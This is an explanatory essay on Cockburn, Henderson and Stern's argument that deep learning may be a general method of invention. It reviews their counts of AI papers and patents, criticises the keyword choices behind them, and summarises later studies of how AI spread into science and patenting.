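# Cockburn, Henderson and Stern's study of AI as a method of invention

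## What is an "invention of a method of invention", and why might AI be one?

Economists use the phrase "invention of a method of invention" for a discovery that gives researchers a new way to make many further discoveries. A new technique for breeding corn is one example. A single new variety raises harvests wherever it grows well, but breeders can use the technique to produce one variety after another, for soils and climates that its inventor never considered. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, argued that deep learning, which is machine learning with neural networks of many layers, may be such an invention, with uses in a very wide range of fields. If so, its effect on research could in time outweigh its direct effect on factories and offices.

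Iain Cockburn teaches at Boston University, Rebecca Henderson at Harvard and Scott Stern at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Their text exists in three versions. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2017) wrote a draft, dated 11 September 2017, for a conference on the economics of AI that the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organization, held in Toronto that week. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2018) released a revised version as NBER working paper 24449 in March 2018. The final version, which is close in wording to the working paper, came out in May 2019 as a chapter of the conference volume, *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence: An Agenda*. In the draft they stressed that their idea was only a hypothesis. In the chapter they kept that reservation by using conditional sentences, and described their discussion of the idea as "largely speculative".

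### Hybrid corn

The phrase comes from Zvi Griliches, an economist at the University of Chicago. In *Hybrid Corn* (1957), an article in *Econometrica*, he asked why American farmers took up hybrid seed at such different times and speeds. His dissertation of the same year and title contains a fuller history of the seed.

Breeders make hybrid corn in stages. They first pollinate plants with their own pollen for four years or more, discarding the poor ones, until they have pure "inbred lines". These lines are weak and yield little, but crossing two unrelated lines restores the vigor, and some of the crosses clearly outdo the original corn. G. H. Shull suggested this procedure in 1908, but it was no use commercially. The crossed seed had to grow on one of the weak inbred plants, so there was little of it, the kernels did not fit ordinary planting machines, and the price was high. In 1918 Donald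 Jones, at the Connecticut Agricultural Experiment Station, proposed the "double cross" to get around this. The breeder crosses inbred line A with B and C with D, and then crosses the two resulting hybrids, so the seed for sale grows on a vigorous hybrid plant.

Jones had supplied a procedure that breeders still had to carry out separately for each area, since a hybrid that suits one growing season may fail in another. This is why Griliches described hybrid corn as "an invention of a method of inventing". In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, a shorter account for the journal *Science*, Griliches (1960) instead wrote "a new method of innovating". The current wording, "invention of a method of invention", is a later paraphrase. Evenson and Kislev (2005) already attributed it to Griliches in *The Evenson-Kislev "Research As Search" Model and the Green Revolution*, where they applied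 the same analysis to the new crop varieties of the Green Revolution in developing countries.

The method was worth far more than any single variety. Hybrids yielded roughly 15 to 20 percent more than the corn they replaced, a margin that varied little by region. In Iowa, their share of corn acreage rose from 6 percent in 1935 to 90 percent in 1940. Cockburn and colleagues see the method's greater value as the main lesson of the case, together with a change in what they call the breeders' "playbook", or general approach. They describe the older playbook as improving self-fertilization. That description is loose, at least for corn, because in Griliches's history self-pollination is a step in the hybrid method, and the seed that hybrids replaced was open-pollinated.

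Griliches himself used the phrase to make a different point, about delay. For each area he fitted an S-shaped curve,

P = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt)),

where P is the percentage of corn land under hybrids at time t, K is the ceiling that P approaches, b is the speed of the climb and a fixes its position in time. Parts of Iowa and northern Illinois reached 10 percent in 1936, and parts of Alabama and Georgia only after 1948. It would be wrong, Griliches argued, to put this down to slow southern farmers. Good hybrids for the South hardly existed before the mid-1940s, because seed companies went first to the areas with the largest markets and most southern experiment stations had produced little. A method of invention therefore pays off in a given place only after somebody has gone to the expense of applying it there. In their 2017 draft Cockburn and colleagues drew this lesson too, and expected uneven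 adoption of any such method. The matching passage of the chapter mentions only the larger economic impact.

### General-purpose technologies

Hybridization was powerful within plant breeding but irrelevant to fields such as metallurgy. Economists use a separate concept, the general-purpose technology, to describe breadth of use. Cockburn and colleagues give the usual three criteria: the technology has applications across many sectors, it prompts further innovation in those sectors, and it keeps improving rapidly. Their standard example is the electric motor, which changed manufacturing, farming, shops and house building, often through new layouts and forms of organization that took decades to work out.

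Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg argued in a 1995 paper that such technologies tend to attract too little investment. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a better computer chip costs 100 to develop and that three industries would each gain 50 from it. The chip is worth 150, but the chip maker can collect only half of that through its prices. It would earn 75 and spend 100, so it doesn't develop the chip. Now suppose that a fourth industry could gain 60 by redesigning its products around the chip. It would pay 30 of this to the chip maker, whose income would rise to 105, enough to cover the cost of development. But the fourth industry would keep only 30 and the redesign costs 40, so it stays out. If all of them took part, they would gain 210 in total at a cost of 140. They don't invest because the chip maker ignores the benefit to its customers, and each customer ignores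 the benefit to the chip maker and the other customers.

Research tools have their own incentive problem, which Cockburn and colleagues take from the economist Suzanne Scotchmer. The inventor of a tool completes only the first stage, and the valuable product comes later, often from another firm. If the inventor has weak rights over the tool, they may never make it. If the rights are strong and there is no workable way to write contracts over uses that nobody can yet foresee, the inventor may block the later firms. A technology that is both general-purpose and a method of invention would have both problems, which is largely why Cockburn and colleagues wanted to know whether AI contains one.

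### Three branches of AI

Cockburn and colleagues did not think that AI as a whole qualified as an invention of a method of invention. They divided the field into three branches with separate histories.

Symbolic systems apply explicit rules to symbols to imitate the logical steps of human reasoning. This approach led the field in its early decades and produced programs that could play parts of a chess game, hold simple conversations or help with medical diagnosis. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern judged that it had stalled and had never been central to commercial AI.

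Robotics covers systems that sense a physical environment and act in it. Its great commercial success was the industrial robot, which repeats a programmed task inside a cage on a factory floor. The authors consider it closer to a sophisticated machine tool than to AI. From around 1990, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and others built more responsive machines, programmed to react to a range of stimuli. This approach led to the Roomba vacuum cleaner.

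Learning systems improve their predictions from data, and the most important of them are neural networks. A neural network turns inputs into outputs through adjustable weights and thresholds, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between the outputs and reality. The idea dates from the 1950s and went in and out of fashion. From the 1980s until the mid-2000s, adding data and layers did not easily fix its weaknesses. New training techniques then allowed networks to keep improving as data sets grew, and in 2012 a deep network did surprisingly well in ImageNet, an image recognition competition.

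All of this describes the field before large language models. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern could still write that recent advances in both deep learning and robotics needed a good deal of human planning and applied to fairly narrow problems, such as recognizing faces or playing Go. They argued that deep learning was general because one technique could serve very many narrow problems, each with its own data.

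### Sorting the technologies

Since a technology can be general-purpose, a method of invention, both or neither, the authors arranged their examples in a two-by-two table.

| | Not general-purpose | General-purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Not a method of invention | Industrial robots, such as the Fanuc R2000 | Sense-and-react robots, such as autonomous vehicles |
| Method of invention | Fixed algorithms, such as those behind fMRI | Deep learning |

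An industrial robot makes cars more cheaply, but it does one job in one setting and has little effect on how engineers develop new cars. Robots that sense and react might spread through many sectors, which would make them general-purpose, but most would still do production work. Cockburn and colleagues are firmer about robotics being general-purpose in their table than in the surrounding text, where they saw only limited evidence that robots were spreading beyond factories and wrote that further advances "may" qualify robotics as general-purpose. They also noted that some robots are exceptions to the focus on production, such as space probes, which have been very important research tools in planetary science.

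Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which maps activity in the living brain, depends on programs that process the scanner's signals by fixed instructions. These programs gave neuroscientists a new way of doing experiments, but they are of no use for designing a battery. The OncoMouse, a mouse genetically engineered for research, is a similar case from biomedicine. Deep learning is the only example in the remaining cell, which is for methods of invention that are useful in many fields. Researchers in almost any field have something to classify or predict, and they can train the same family of algorithms on data about galaxies, molecules or invoices.

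The table does not quite match the three branches. Robotics fills two cells, symbolic systems are not named, and fMRI software does not clearly belong to any branch. The low expectations for symbolic systems are based on that branch's record up to 2017, not on the table.

### Cheaper research and new questions

A research tool can be useful both directly and in research, and Cockburn, Henderson and Stern's favorite historical example is the optical lens. As spectacles, lenses improved people's sight. As microscopes and telescopes, they made very small and very distant things visible, and whole fields of research followed. The paper dates the invention of lenses to the seventeenth century, which is about right for microscopes and telescopes, but spectacles are some three hundred years older. This matters a little for the argument, because it means a technology can be in everyday use for centuries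 before it changes research.

Their modern example is Atomwise, a start-up that used neural networks to predict which molecules would act on a given biological target. Chemists already had "docking" programs, which estimate how well a molecule fits a protein, and the company reported that its networks did far better. Good predictions lower costs by avoiding laboratory tests on molecules that would have failed, but they leave the rest of the process unchanged. The more ambitious hope was that networks would find patterns in large, disparate collections of clinical and biophysical data, letting researchers take on problems that had been out of reach. The authors borrow an image from genetics, of machines that "learn to read the genome" in ways that people cannot.

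Atomwise is better evidence for the saving than for the new questions, and the evidence for the saving came from the company's own tests. No drug found this way had reached the market when the authors wrote. Choosing a molecule is also only one stage of drug development. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, lists it after choosing a disease target and a therapeutic mechanism, and before clinical trials, which take more than ten years and cost about $2 billion per drug. Better screening shortens the trials only indirectly, if at all, by supplying stronger candidates.

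Definitions differ on how much a tool must change research to count as a method of invention. In their 2017 draft, Cockburn and colleagues described a faster workstation as a general tool but not a new method of invention, because researchers everywhere can use it without working differently. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) defines the category more loosely, as inventions that make research and development more efficient through better observation, analysis, communication or organization. The workstation would probably meet this definition. Deep learning can meet it just by making screening cheaper, whereas the stricter definition requires evidence that scientists have changed their approach.

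Matthew Mitchell, an economist at the University of Toronto who discussed the study at the conference, suggested that machine learning might be a general-purpose technology for imitation as much as for innovation. In *Comment on "The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation"*, Mitchell (2019) pointed out that it finds what already works and exploits it, which makes it "a sophisticated sort of mimicking". A news aggregator that uses machine learning to match readers with other people's articles is arguably both innovation and imitation. The difference matters for patents and copyright, because cheaper innovation usually weakens the case for strong protection, while cheaper imitation strengthens it.

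### What each half of the claim predicts

If deep learning is only a general-purpose technology, it should spread through many sectors and lead to new products and processes there, while research continues much as before. If it is also a method of invention, research itself should change. Cockburn and colleagues expected scientists to rely less on small, carefully prepared data sets and more on large pools of unstructured data, which a network can use to predict events that had resisted systematic study. The same researchers, with the same budget, would then produce more new ideas, or different kinds of ideas, which economists would describe as a shift in the "ideas production function". In that case, Cockburn and colleagues expected larger gains in growth and productivity, but also sharper short-run disruption to jobs and to how firms are organized.

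Baily and colleagues use three inventions to explain the difference for growth. The light bulb raised output per hour as it spread, but growth returned to its earlier rate once everyone had one. The electric dynamo had a longer effect because it kept improving and prompting other inventions. The microscope made research more productive, which can raise growth for as long as the research continues. Baily and colleagues found traits of both the dynamo and the microscope in generative AI, the newer systems that produce text, images and code.

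The prediction that AI will spread across fields is much easier to check than the prediction that it will change how scientists work. Cockburn and colleagues looked for the spread in the subject headings of journals and the classes of patents. Those records are less useful for detecting a change in how scientists work, because a paper that uses a neural network to speed up a routine measurement counts the same as a paper that would have been impossible without one.

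## How were AI papers and patents counted, and what did the counts show?

Cockburn and colleagues assembled one data set of academic papers and another of American patents to find out whether AI was spreading across fields. They believed nobody had yet built a systematic database of both for AI as a whole. They sorted the papers and patents into learning systems, robotics and symbolic systems, mostly by keyword search, and then looked at which class was growing and where.

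### The papers

Cockburn and colleagues searched the Web of Science, a large index of academic publications, for journal articles and books that matched any of 38 terms, such as "neural networks", "robotics" and "symbolic reasoning". Each term belonged to one class, so the matching term also determined the publication's class. The search returned 98,124 publications. They dropped those that combined classes, which left 95,840, dated from 1990 to 2015.

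| | Papers, 1990–2015 | US patents, 1990–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning systems | 58,853 (61.4%) | 3,832 (28%) |
| Robotics | 20,655 (21.6%) | 5,524 (40%) |
| Symbolic systems | 11,938 (12.5%) | 3,930 (29%) |
| Total, including general AI | 95,840 | 13,615 |

About 85 percent of the papers had an author at an academic institution, and about a quarter had an author in the United States.

Cockburn, Henderson and Stern separated research on AI from research that uses it by the subject of the outlet. They counted AI papers in computer science outlets as computer science and those in any other outlet as application publications. Under this rule, 56 percent of the papers were application publications.

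The rule is easy to apply but rough. Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier (2020) used the same index in *Deep Learning in Science* and explain that it takes a paper's subject from the journal. A new learning algorithm published in a statistics journal therefore counts as an application publication even if nobody has applied it yet, while a biologist's paper that uses a neural network is not counted as one if it appears in a computing journal. Most of the papers that Bianchini and colleagues found had more than one subject, and Cockburn and colleagues do not explain how they handled such cases.

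The sample may also undercount computer science, because it consists of journal articles and books, and computer scientists publish much of their important work at conferences. For example, the 2012 paper on the network that did so well in the ImageNet competition appeared in conference proceedings, so the sample may well not contain it. Leaving out conference papers would understate computer science's output and overstate the share of application publications. It could also make the field look stagnant when its researchers were turning to faster ways of publishing.

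### The patents

Cockburn and colleagues first collected the 7,347 patents in the US patent office's classes for artificial intelligence (number 706) and robots (number 901), and sorted them by subclass. They then searched the titles of all patents for the same keywords as before, which gave 8,640. Removing the overlap between the two sets left 13,615 patents.

The first owner was a company for 91 percent of these patents and a university for 7 percent. American firms held 59 percent, firms from Asian countries other than China 28 percent, and Chinese firms 0.4 percent.

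The patents give much weaker evidence than the papers that AI was spreading. About 77 percent of them concern computing, against 2 percent for medicine and less than 1 percent for chemicals. The counting method probably explains some of this, because a drug company that discovers a molecule with a neural network will usually patent the molecule under a title that does not mention the network. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data*, Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2022) applied the same keyword list to abstracts, claims and descriptions as well as titles and found 67,187 patents, although their period was also five years longer.

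Cockburn and colleagues also calculated how concentrated patent ownership was in each application sector, using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index,

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²,

where each s is one owner's share of the sector's patents. With shares in percent, a single owner gives 10,000 and a hundred equal owners give 100. The published values run from 78 for mechanical applications to 367 for data and storage, so on the usual percentage scale ownership was very dispersed. The authors print these figures without discussing them, even though they go on to worry about monopoly.

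### Which keywords went where

The learning class is much wider than deep learning, the technology the argument is about. "Deep learning" is only one of its thirteen terms, and others, such as "machine learning" and "Bayesian belief networks", cover many older methods. Bianchini and colleagues considered the definition too broad for their own study of deep learning. In their search, which ran to 2018, "deep learning" alone matched 15,085 documents, and adding "neural network" raised the number to 219,782. Some of those networks have only one hidden layer. Cockburn and colleagues refer at one point to the growth of "deep learning publications", but the chart they are describing shows the whole learning class.

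Several terms are also in a surprising class, and the errors do not all favor the same conclusion.

| Term | Class in the study | Problem | Likely effect on the learning count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic theorist | Learning | A symbolic program | Slightly too high |
| Knowledge representation and reasoning | Learning | Mainly a symbolic topic | Too high |
| Decision-making | Learning | Often has nothing to do with AI | Too high, especially in applications |
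| Computer vision | Robotics | Came to rely on deep learning | Too low, especially after 2012 |
| Natural language processing, pattern recognition | Symbolic | Came to rely on learning | Too low |
| Sensor networks | Robotics | Often a telecommunications topic | None, but robotics too high |

The clearest mistake concerns the Logic Theorist, a 1950s program by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon that *Intanify AI Platform* (2025) lists as a typical symbolic reasoning system. It is also the least important mistake, because few papers published after 1990 can have been about the program.

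"Decision-making" could distort the counts more, because doctors, managers and economists often use the phrase. Any of their papers that entered the sample this way would count as learning papers and, because of where they appeared, as application publications. If many did, this might help explain why economics already had 292 learning papers in 2004–2006, more than biology or medicine. But economists were already using neural networks for forecasting by then, and Cockburn and colleagues do not report how many papers each term brought in.

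Classifying computer vision as robotics works against the study's own thesis. Deep learning had its most famous success in image recognition, but the study counted an image recognition paper as robotics if it matched only "computer vision". If the paper also matched "deep learning", it fell into two classes and the study dropped it. The study dropped only 2,284 papers, or 2.3 percent of the original search, so the misclassified papers are probably the larger problem. As vision and language researchers adopted neural networks, the study would have recorded part of the rise of learning as growth in robotics and symbolic systems.

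Cockburn and colleagues report in a parenthesis that they tried several variants of the keyword list, as well as other algorithmic approaches, and found no meaningful difference in the set of publications. This gives some reassurance about which papers entered the sample, but less about how the papers were classified. Moving "computer vision" from robotics to learning, for example, would leave the set of papers almost unchanged but could alter the growth of both classes. Cockburn and colleagues do not print the variants or their results.

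Other researchers have tested their terms more openly. Liu, Shapira and Yue (2021), in *Tracking developments in artificial intelligence research*, observe that keyword searches depend on the reliability and objectivity of the experts who choose the words. They began with a core search for terms that clearly belong to AI, and then calculated a "hit ratio" for each further candidate:

hit ratio = papers matching both the candidate and the core search / all papers matching the candidate.

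They accepted a term if at least 70 percent of the papers matching it also matched the core search, and rejected it if 30 percent or less did. For terms in between, they read 25 randomly chosen abstracts that the core search had missed, and kept the term if more than half were about AI. In a hypothetical case where 10,000 papers match "decision-making" and 1,500 of them also match the core search, the ratio is 15 percent, so they would reject the term. Cockburn and colleagues report no check of this kind.

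The choice of method can also affect whether AI looks like a general-purpose technology. Hötte and colleagues compared four ways of identifying AI patents and found the strongest signs of a general-purpose technology with this keyword list. They warned that anyone who wanted that result could get it by choosing the right keywords. The published version of their work, *Measuring artificial intelligence* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2025), reports that all four methods agreed on only about 1.4 percent of the patents that at least one of them identified.

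### Growth before and after 2009

In 1990 each class had fewer than a hundred papers. By the end of the period each had more than a thousand a year, and learning had far more than the other two, with its lead growing particularly after 2009. But patents in all three classes grew at fairly similar rates, and robotics still had the most in 2014. Growth in learning patents sped up in the last few years, and Cockburn and colleagues expected more to appear, since patent offices take years to examine an application.

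In what they call their key empirical exercise, Cockburn, Henderson and Stern examined where AI papers were published. The number in computer science journals stagnated or even fell slightly, while the number elsewhere rose steeply. By 2015, nearly two-thirds of AI papers were outside computer science. Application publications increased after 2009 in both robotics and learning, but the rise in learning was steeper and lasted longer. Learning application publications more than doubled within seven years and came to make up just under half of all AI papers.

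The 2015 figures are estimates. The data stopped on 30 September, so Cockburn and colleagues multiplied each count by 4/3 to fill in the last three months. For example, 900 papers by September would become 1,200 for the year. This adjustment affects the claim that learning application publications doubled, but it affects the shares less because the same multiplier applies to the part and the whole and cancels out. They would be wrong only if computer science outlets and other outlets differed in how much of their year's output the index had recorded by September.

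Cockburn, Henderson and Stern found the date of the upturn informative because it fitted accounts of deep learning's unexpectedly good performance. The fit is loose, since learning papers were already outpacing those in the other AI fields in 2009, three years before the ImageNet result. The new training techniques of the mid-2000s are a better candidate for the early part of the rise, but the study has no separate count of papers that used them. The researchers also mention, but do not publish, evidence that work citing Geoffrey Hinton and other leaders of deep learning had accelerated sharply.

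Researchers outside the United States led the upswing. Until 2000, learning made up about the same share of AI papers in the United States as elsewhere. The American share then fell well behind and caught up only around 2013. Cockburn and colleagues took this as support for the view that American interest in learning had been "faddish", and suggested that other countries, notably Canada, had used the opportunity to build expertise. Their charts show the American gap, but they combine all other countries in a single line, so they can't show anything about Canada.

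### Field by field

A final set of counts compares 2004–2006 with 2013–2015 in computer science and eleven other named fields. Cockburn and colleagues highlighted medicine, radiology and economics, where learning papers increased much faster than robotics or symbolic papers. In medicine, for instance, learning papers rose from 231 to 516, while robotics papers rose only from 69 to 83.

The three fields that the authors name are not typical of the eleven. Learning papers grew faster than both other classes only in those three and in biology. In physics, learning papers rose by 13 percent and robotics papers by 135 percent. In mathematics, learning papers fell slightly.

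The totals below are new sums of the counts for the eleven fields in Cockburn and colleagues' working paper, and the growth rates are calculated from them. The study itself does not add up the fields.

| Papers outside computer science | 2004–2006 | 2013–2015 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning, all eleven fields | 2,903 | 5,092 | 75% |
| Robotics, all eleven fields | 1,006 | 1,262 | 25% |
| Symbolic, all eleven fields | 673 | 873 | 30% |
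| Learning, without telecommunications | 2,612 | 4,688 | 79% |
| Robotics, without telecommunications | 353 | 861 | 144% |
| Symbolic, without telecommunications | 622 | 785 | 26% |

Over all eleven fields, learning clearly grew the fastest, and its share of the three classes rose from 63.4 to 70.5 percent. Nearly all of this shift depends on telecommunications, which accounted for 653 of the 1,006 robotics papers in 2004–2006. By 2013–2015, its robotics papers had fallen to 401. Its counts were probably high because the term "sensor networks" brought in research on wireless equipment that has little to do with robots. Without telecommunications, robotics grew faster than learning, though from a small base, and learning's share rose only from 72.8 to 74.0 percent.

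Learning therefore dominated AI research in these other fields before deep learning became popular, and it kept its position as AI research in general expanded. About three-quarters of the additional papers outside telecommunications were learning papers. This is evidence that learning spread, but weaker evidence that applied researchers turned toward it and away from other kinds of AI. The published counts don't show whether many of the new robotics papers were really about image recognition with neural networks. If they were, counting "computer vision" as robotics could be hiding such a turn.

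Some of the neurology papers counted as learning may not concern AI, because neuroscientists also use the words "neural network" for networks of living cells. Bianchini and colleagues noticed this ambiguity in their own search but kept the term because they judged the confusion to be limited to neuroscience and too small to affect their results. It could matter more in Cockburn, Henderson and Stern's smaller sample. Neurology's learning papers increased from 271 to 970, the largest rise in any of the eleven fields and almost a third of the total increase. If none of the neurology papers concerned AI, learning papers would have grown by 57 percent instead of 75.

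The counts for computer science also do not quite fit the study's account of symbolic systems as a stalled branch. Symbolic papers in that field rose by 36 percent, twice as much as learning papers. The symbolic class includes "natural language processing" and "pattern recognition", so much of that growth may have come from researchers using learning methods.

The table is also incomplete. The eleven fields contain about 36 percent of all the papers and computer science another 44 percent, which leaves about a fifth of the sample in unlisted subjects. Those papers make up more than a third of all application publications. Many of them are probably in engineering, since Bianchini and colleagues found almost as many deep learning papers there as in computer science. An engineering journal could plausibly publish real applications, but also work on the algorithms themselves.

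Cockburn and colleagues do not adjust any of these counts for the growth of science as a whole, for example by dividing the AI papers in a field by all the papers in it. Researchers published more papers in most fields over this period, so some of the 75 percent increase would have happened even if AI's share of papers had stayed the same.

### How much the authors claimed

In the abstract of the 2018 working paper, Cockburn and colleagues report "strong evidence" of a shift toward application-oriented learning research since 2009. They are more cautious in the main text, where they call the findings preliminary and claim direct evidence for "at least one of our hypotheses", namely that learning-oriented AI has some of the features of a general-purpose technology.

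Even that claim covers only part of the usual definition. Papers in many fields are reasonable evidence that a technology is used across sectors. A rising number of papers is weaker evidence that it keeps improving, because it measures how much work researchers are doing, not how well the technology performs. The remaining criterion is that the technology prompts further innovation where people use it, which in turn feeds back into the technology. Cockburn and colleagues did not trace such spillovers between fields, and thought it was probably far too early to look for them.

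Cockburn, Henderson and Stern did not test the other hypothesis, that deep learning changes how researchers make discoveries. They wrote that it would be useful to identify more precisely what kind of research the papers contained, which would have meant reading them or at least classifying their methods. They said only that the shift since 2009 was "consistent with" a new method of invention.

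## What have later studies and events shown about AI as a method of invention?

Later researchers had more data and better search methods than Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, and most confirm that AI spread quickly in the 2010s. They agree less about which kind of AI spread, and least about whether it changed how scientists make discoveries.

### Recounting the patents

D'Alessandro (2025), in *A Deep Learning procedure for the identification of Artificial Intelligence technologies*, used language models instead of a plain keyword search to identify AI patents. D'Alessandro started with about 10,000 patent applications that clearly concern learning or symbolic systems and a similar number that clearly concern robotics. For each group, D'Alessandro trained a model to distinguish such patents from unrelated ones and ran it on several million applications linked to the group by citations, keywords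 or technology classes. The two models identified 479,216 patent families (sets of applications that protect the same invention) first filed between 1980 and 2021.

More than 60 percent of the learning and symbolic patents that the model accepted contain none of D'Alessandro's own search terms in their title or abstract. If most of these are AI patents, a search of titles alone, like the one Cockburn and colleagues used, must miss many AI patents. In testing, the model was correct on 96 percent of the patents it accepted, but the test contained few borderline cases, so its accuracy on the millions of real applications is probably lower.

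Patent filings grew steadily from the early 2000s and much faster after 2010. D'Alessandro places the turning point just after 2012, the year of the ImageNet result. From 2013–2015 onward, learning and symbolic systems together had more filings than robotics. Filings dip in the last two years of the data, mainly because patent offices publish applications with a delay.

This supports the idea of a deep learning boom, but it does not test the original three-way split, because learning and symbolic systems share one class. In Cockburn and colleagues' own data, robotics was the largest single class, with 5,524 patents, but learning and symbolic systems together already had 7,762. A combined class can therefore lead even if learning has not overtaken robotics or symbolic systems. Learning probably did drive the later rise. About 70 technology codes are unusually common in D'Alessandro's starting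 set for the combined class. Only four of them are for knowledge-based reasoning, and most of the others are for neural networks, pattern recognition and machine learning. This evidence is indirect, because the list of codes does not show how many patents carry each one.

The timing of the boom also depends on the definition of an AI patent. Hötte and colleagues applied four definitions to the same American patents, and AI patenting grew faster in the 2010s than in the decade before under only two of them.

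| How the method finds AI patents | Patents, 1990–2019 | Growth, 2000–2009 | Growth, 2010–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cockburn and colleagues' keywords | 54,145 | 39% | 377% |
| Citations to scientific papers on AI | 178,004 | 132% | 91% |
| Keywords and computing classes, from the World Intellectual Property Organization | 158,652 | 121% | 302% |
| A trained classifier, from the US patent office | 595,047 | 116% | 107% |

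The keywords describe the themes that became dominant in the 2010s, so they unsurprisingly rise most steeply in that decade. The patent office's classifier counts many older kinds of computing as AI, and by that measure AI made up about a sixth of all American patents in 2019.

Hötte and colleagues also measured how widely other fields draw on AI. Their generality index is 1 minus the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, calculated from each technology field's share of the citations that AI patents receive from outside their own field. If five fields each supply a fifth of the citations, the result is 0.8. The keyword patents score 0.81 and the patent office's set 0.73. Both scores are high, but so are those of biochemistry, nanotechnology and climate technology. AI patents grew faster than most other candidates for a general-purpose technology, though most of these differences were not statistically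 significant. The patent data are compatible with AI being a general-purpose technology but do little to distinguish it from other broad fields.

### AI and robotics

Cockburn and colleagues separated robotics from learning because they expected robots to do mostly production work. Santarelli, Staccioli and Vivarelli (2022), in *Automation and Related Technologies*, argued instead that AI and robotics form a single knowledge base. They found that 742,036 of the US patent applications published from 2002 to 2019, about one in eight, had some connection to AI or robotics. They sorted these into four levels, from core to periphery, by how many of a patent's technology codes concerned robots or AI and how often its text used words from those fields.

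To compare the two technologies, they looked at the industries of the firms that held the patents. Their main measure was cosine similarity,

cos(X, Y) = Σ xᵢyᵢ / (√Σxᵢ² × √Σyᵢ²),

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the numbers of robotics and AI patents from industry i. It equals 1 if both kinds of patent come from the same industries in the same proportions, and 0 if no industry holds both. The result was 0.90 for all patents and 0.93 for the outermost level, but only 0.66 for the core. Over time the periphery became more alike while the core grew further apart.

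The case for a single knowledge base is therefore weakest where the patents are most clearly about robots or AI. Patents at the outermost level mention the search terms relatively few times, and the AI terms include "big data", "virtual reality" and "internet of things". The industries may also look similar only because the same large electronics companies patent both technologies. Santarelli and colleagues thought that both technologies continued the computer revolution more than they started a new one, since computer makers and software services still led the field.

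D'Alessandro has more direct evidence that the branches are merging. The number of patent families that belong to both of his classes, such as those for self-driving vehicles, more than tripled within five years from 2013–2014. Engineers were building learning methods into machines that sense and act, so a keyword scheme that puts each invention in one branch has become harder to defend. The merging does not affect Cockburn, Henderson and Stern's distinction between production tools and research tools, because a self-driving car that runs on a neural network is still mainly a means of transport.

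### Neural networks in the sciences

Patents are a poor guide to how scientists work, and the fullest early study of the subject used papers. Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier (2022), in *Artificial intelligence in science*, trained a language program on 197,439 abstracts in computer science, mathematics and statistics to learn which phrases are associated with "neural network". They kept the 30 most frequent phrases that were specific enough, and found 260,459 documents from 1990 to 2018 that used at least one of them.

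Neural networks were still rare in most of science in 2018, appearing in 2.6 percent of papers in technology, 1 percent in the physical sciences and 0.3 percent in the life sciences. But the life-science share had grown by 47 percent in one year. Growth in the total number of neural-network papers had slowed around 2010, then recovered to about 20 percent a year. The slowdown doesn't fit well with the shift that Cockburn and colleagues dated from 2009, although their learning class was wider and they looked at where the papers appeared.

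Bianchini and colleagues also found a better sign that other fields had adopted the technology as a method of their own. In the early 1990s, about 70 percent of neural-network papers in the life sciences appeared in journals also classified as computer science. By 2018, about 20 percent did. Biologists and doctors were increasingly publishing this work in their own fields' journals, rather than in the joint outlets that new methods often need at first.

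Bianchini and colleagues then asked whether health science papers with neural networks were more original. They collected all 1,081,223 articles from the 100 health journals with the most neural-network papers, and used 356,037 of them in the main statistical analysis. They counted a paper as novel if it cited a pair of journals, such as a neurology journal and a dental journal, that no earlier paper in the sample had cited together, and if another paper cited the same pair within the next three years. A second version of the measure gives more credit when the two journals belong to distant fields, based on how rarely papers cite them alongside the same third journals.

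Across all journals, papers with neural networks were no more or less novel than others, and leaving out computer science journals did not change this. The only clear difference was in combinations within the health sciences, where neural-network papers scored 18.6 percent lower and a typical one was about 3 percentage points less likely to contain any new combination. This result held when the team left out neuroscience, where "neural network" can mean living cells, and when they compared each paper with a similar one from the same journal and year. Papers with neural networks received about 10 percent more citations, but their citation counts also varied more.

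Bianchini and colleagues concluded that health researchers were using neural networks mainly to study familiar subjects in more depth. They proposed the name "emerging general method of invention", dropping "general-purpose" because the technology was still marginal in most fields and it was still disputed whether it was general-purpose. This evidence suggests that researchers before 2019 used neural networks more to improve existing research than to find new questions.

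However, the measure can seriously understate novelty. A team that uses a neural network to discover a new kind of antibiotic, but cites only the usual pharmacology journals, gets no credit for novelty. Leaving out computer science journals also removes the most obvious new combination, a medical problem and a computing method. This exclusion is reasonable, because otherwise every early user of a fashionable tool would look original, but it makes a positive result less likely.

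### Novel papers and narrower science

A later study for the European Commission reached a more favorable conclusion. Bianchini, Di Girolamo and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, examined about 3 million papers in 80 fields from 2000 to 2022. They measured novelty by looking for words, phrases or combinations of them that had never appeared in a title or abstract before and that at least one later paper reused. The odds that a paper introduced a new word were about 8 percent higher if it involved AI, and the odds that it introduced a new combination of phrases were about 22 percent higher. AI papers were also about 40 percent more likely to be among the most cited 1 percent in their field and year.

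The gains were large in fields such as drug targets and cancer imaging, but small or negative in project estimation. The team suggested that AI helps most where knowledge is scattered and few researchers can combine it. They chose the 80 fields partly because AI was common there, so the averages don't represent science as a whole.

Some of this novelty may be new names for AI tools. The team's examples of new terms include DeepDTA, a program that predicts how strongly drugs bind to their targets, and ClassyFire, which classifies chemical compounds. A new program is a real contribution, but a new word for it does not show that anyone has used it to discover something. The 2022 study excluded computer science journals to guard against a similar problem, and this may partly explain why the two results differ.

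Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, used a language model to find AI-assisted work among 41.3 million papers. They found that AI use was associated with large career benefits for individual scientists but a narrower range of research overall. The range of topics shrank by 4.63 percent, and scientists' engagement with one another's work fell by 22 percent, according to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*. A 2024 version of the paper, under the same title, warns that the data cannot fully establish cause and effect. Scientists who take up AI may already work on crowded topics with plenty of data.

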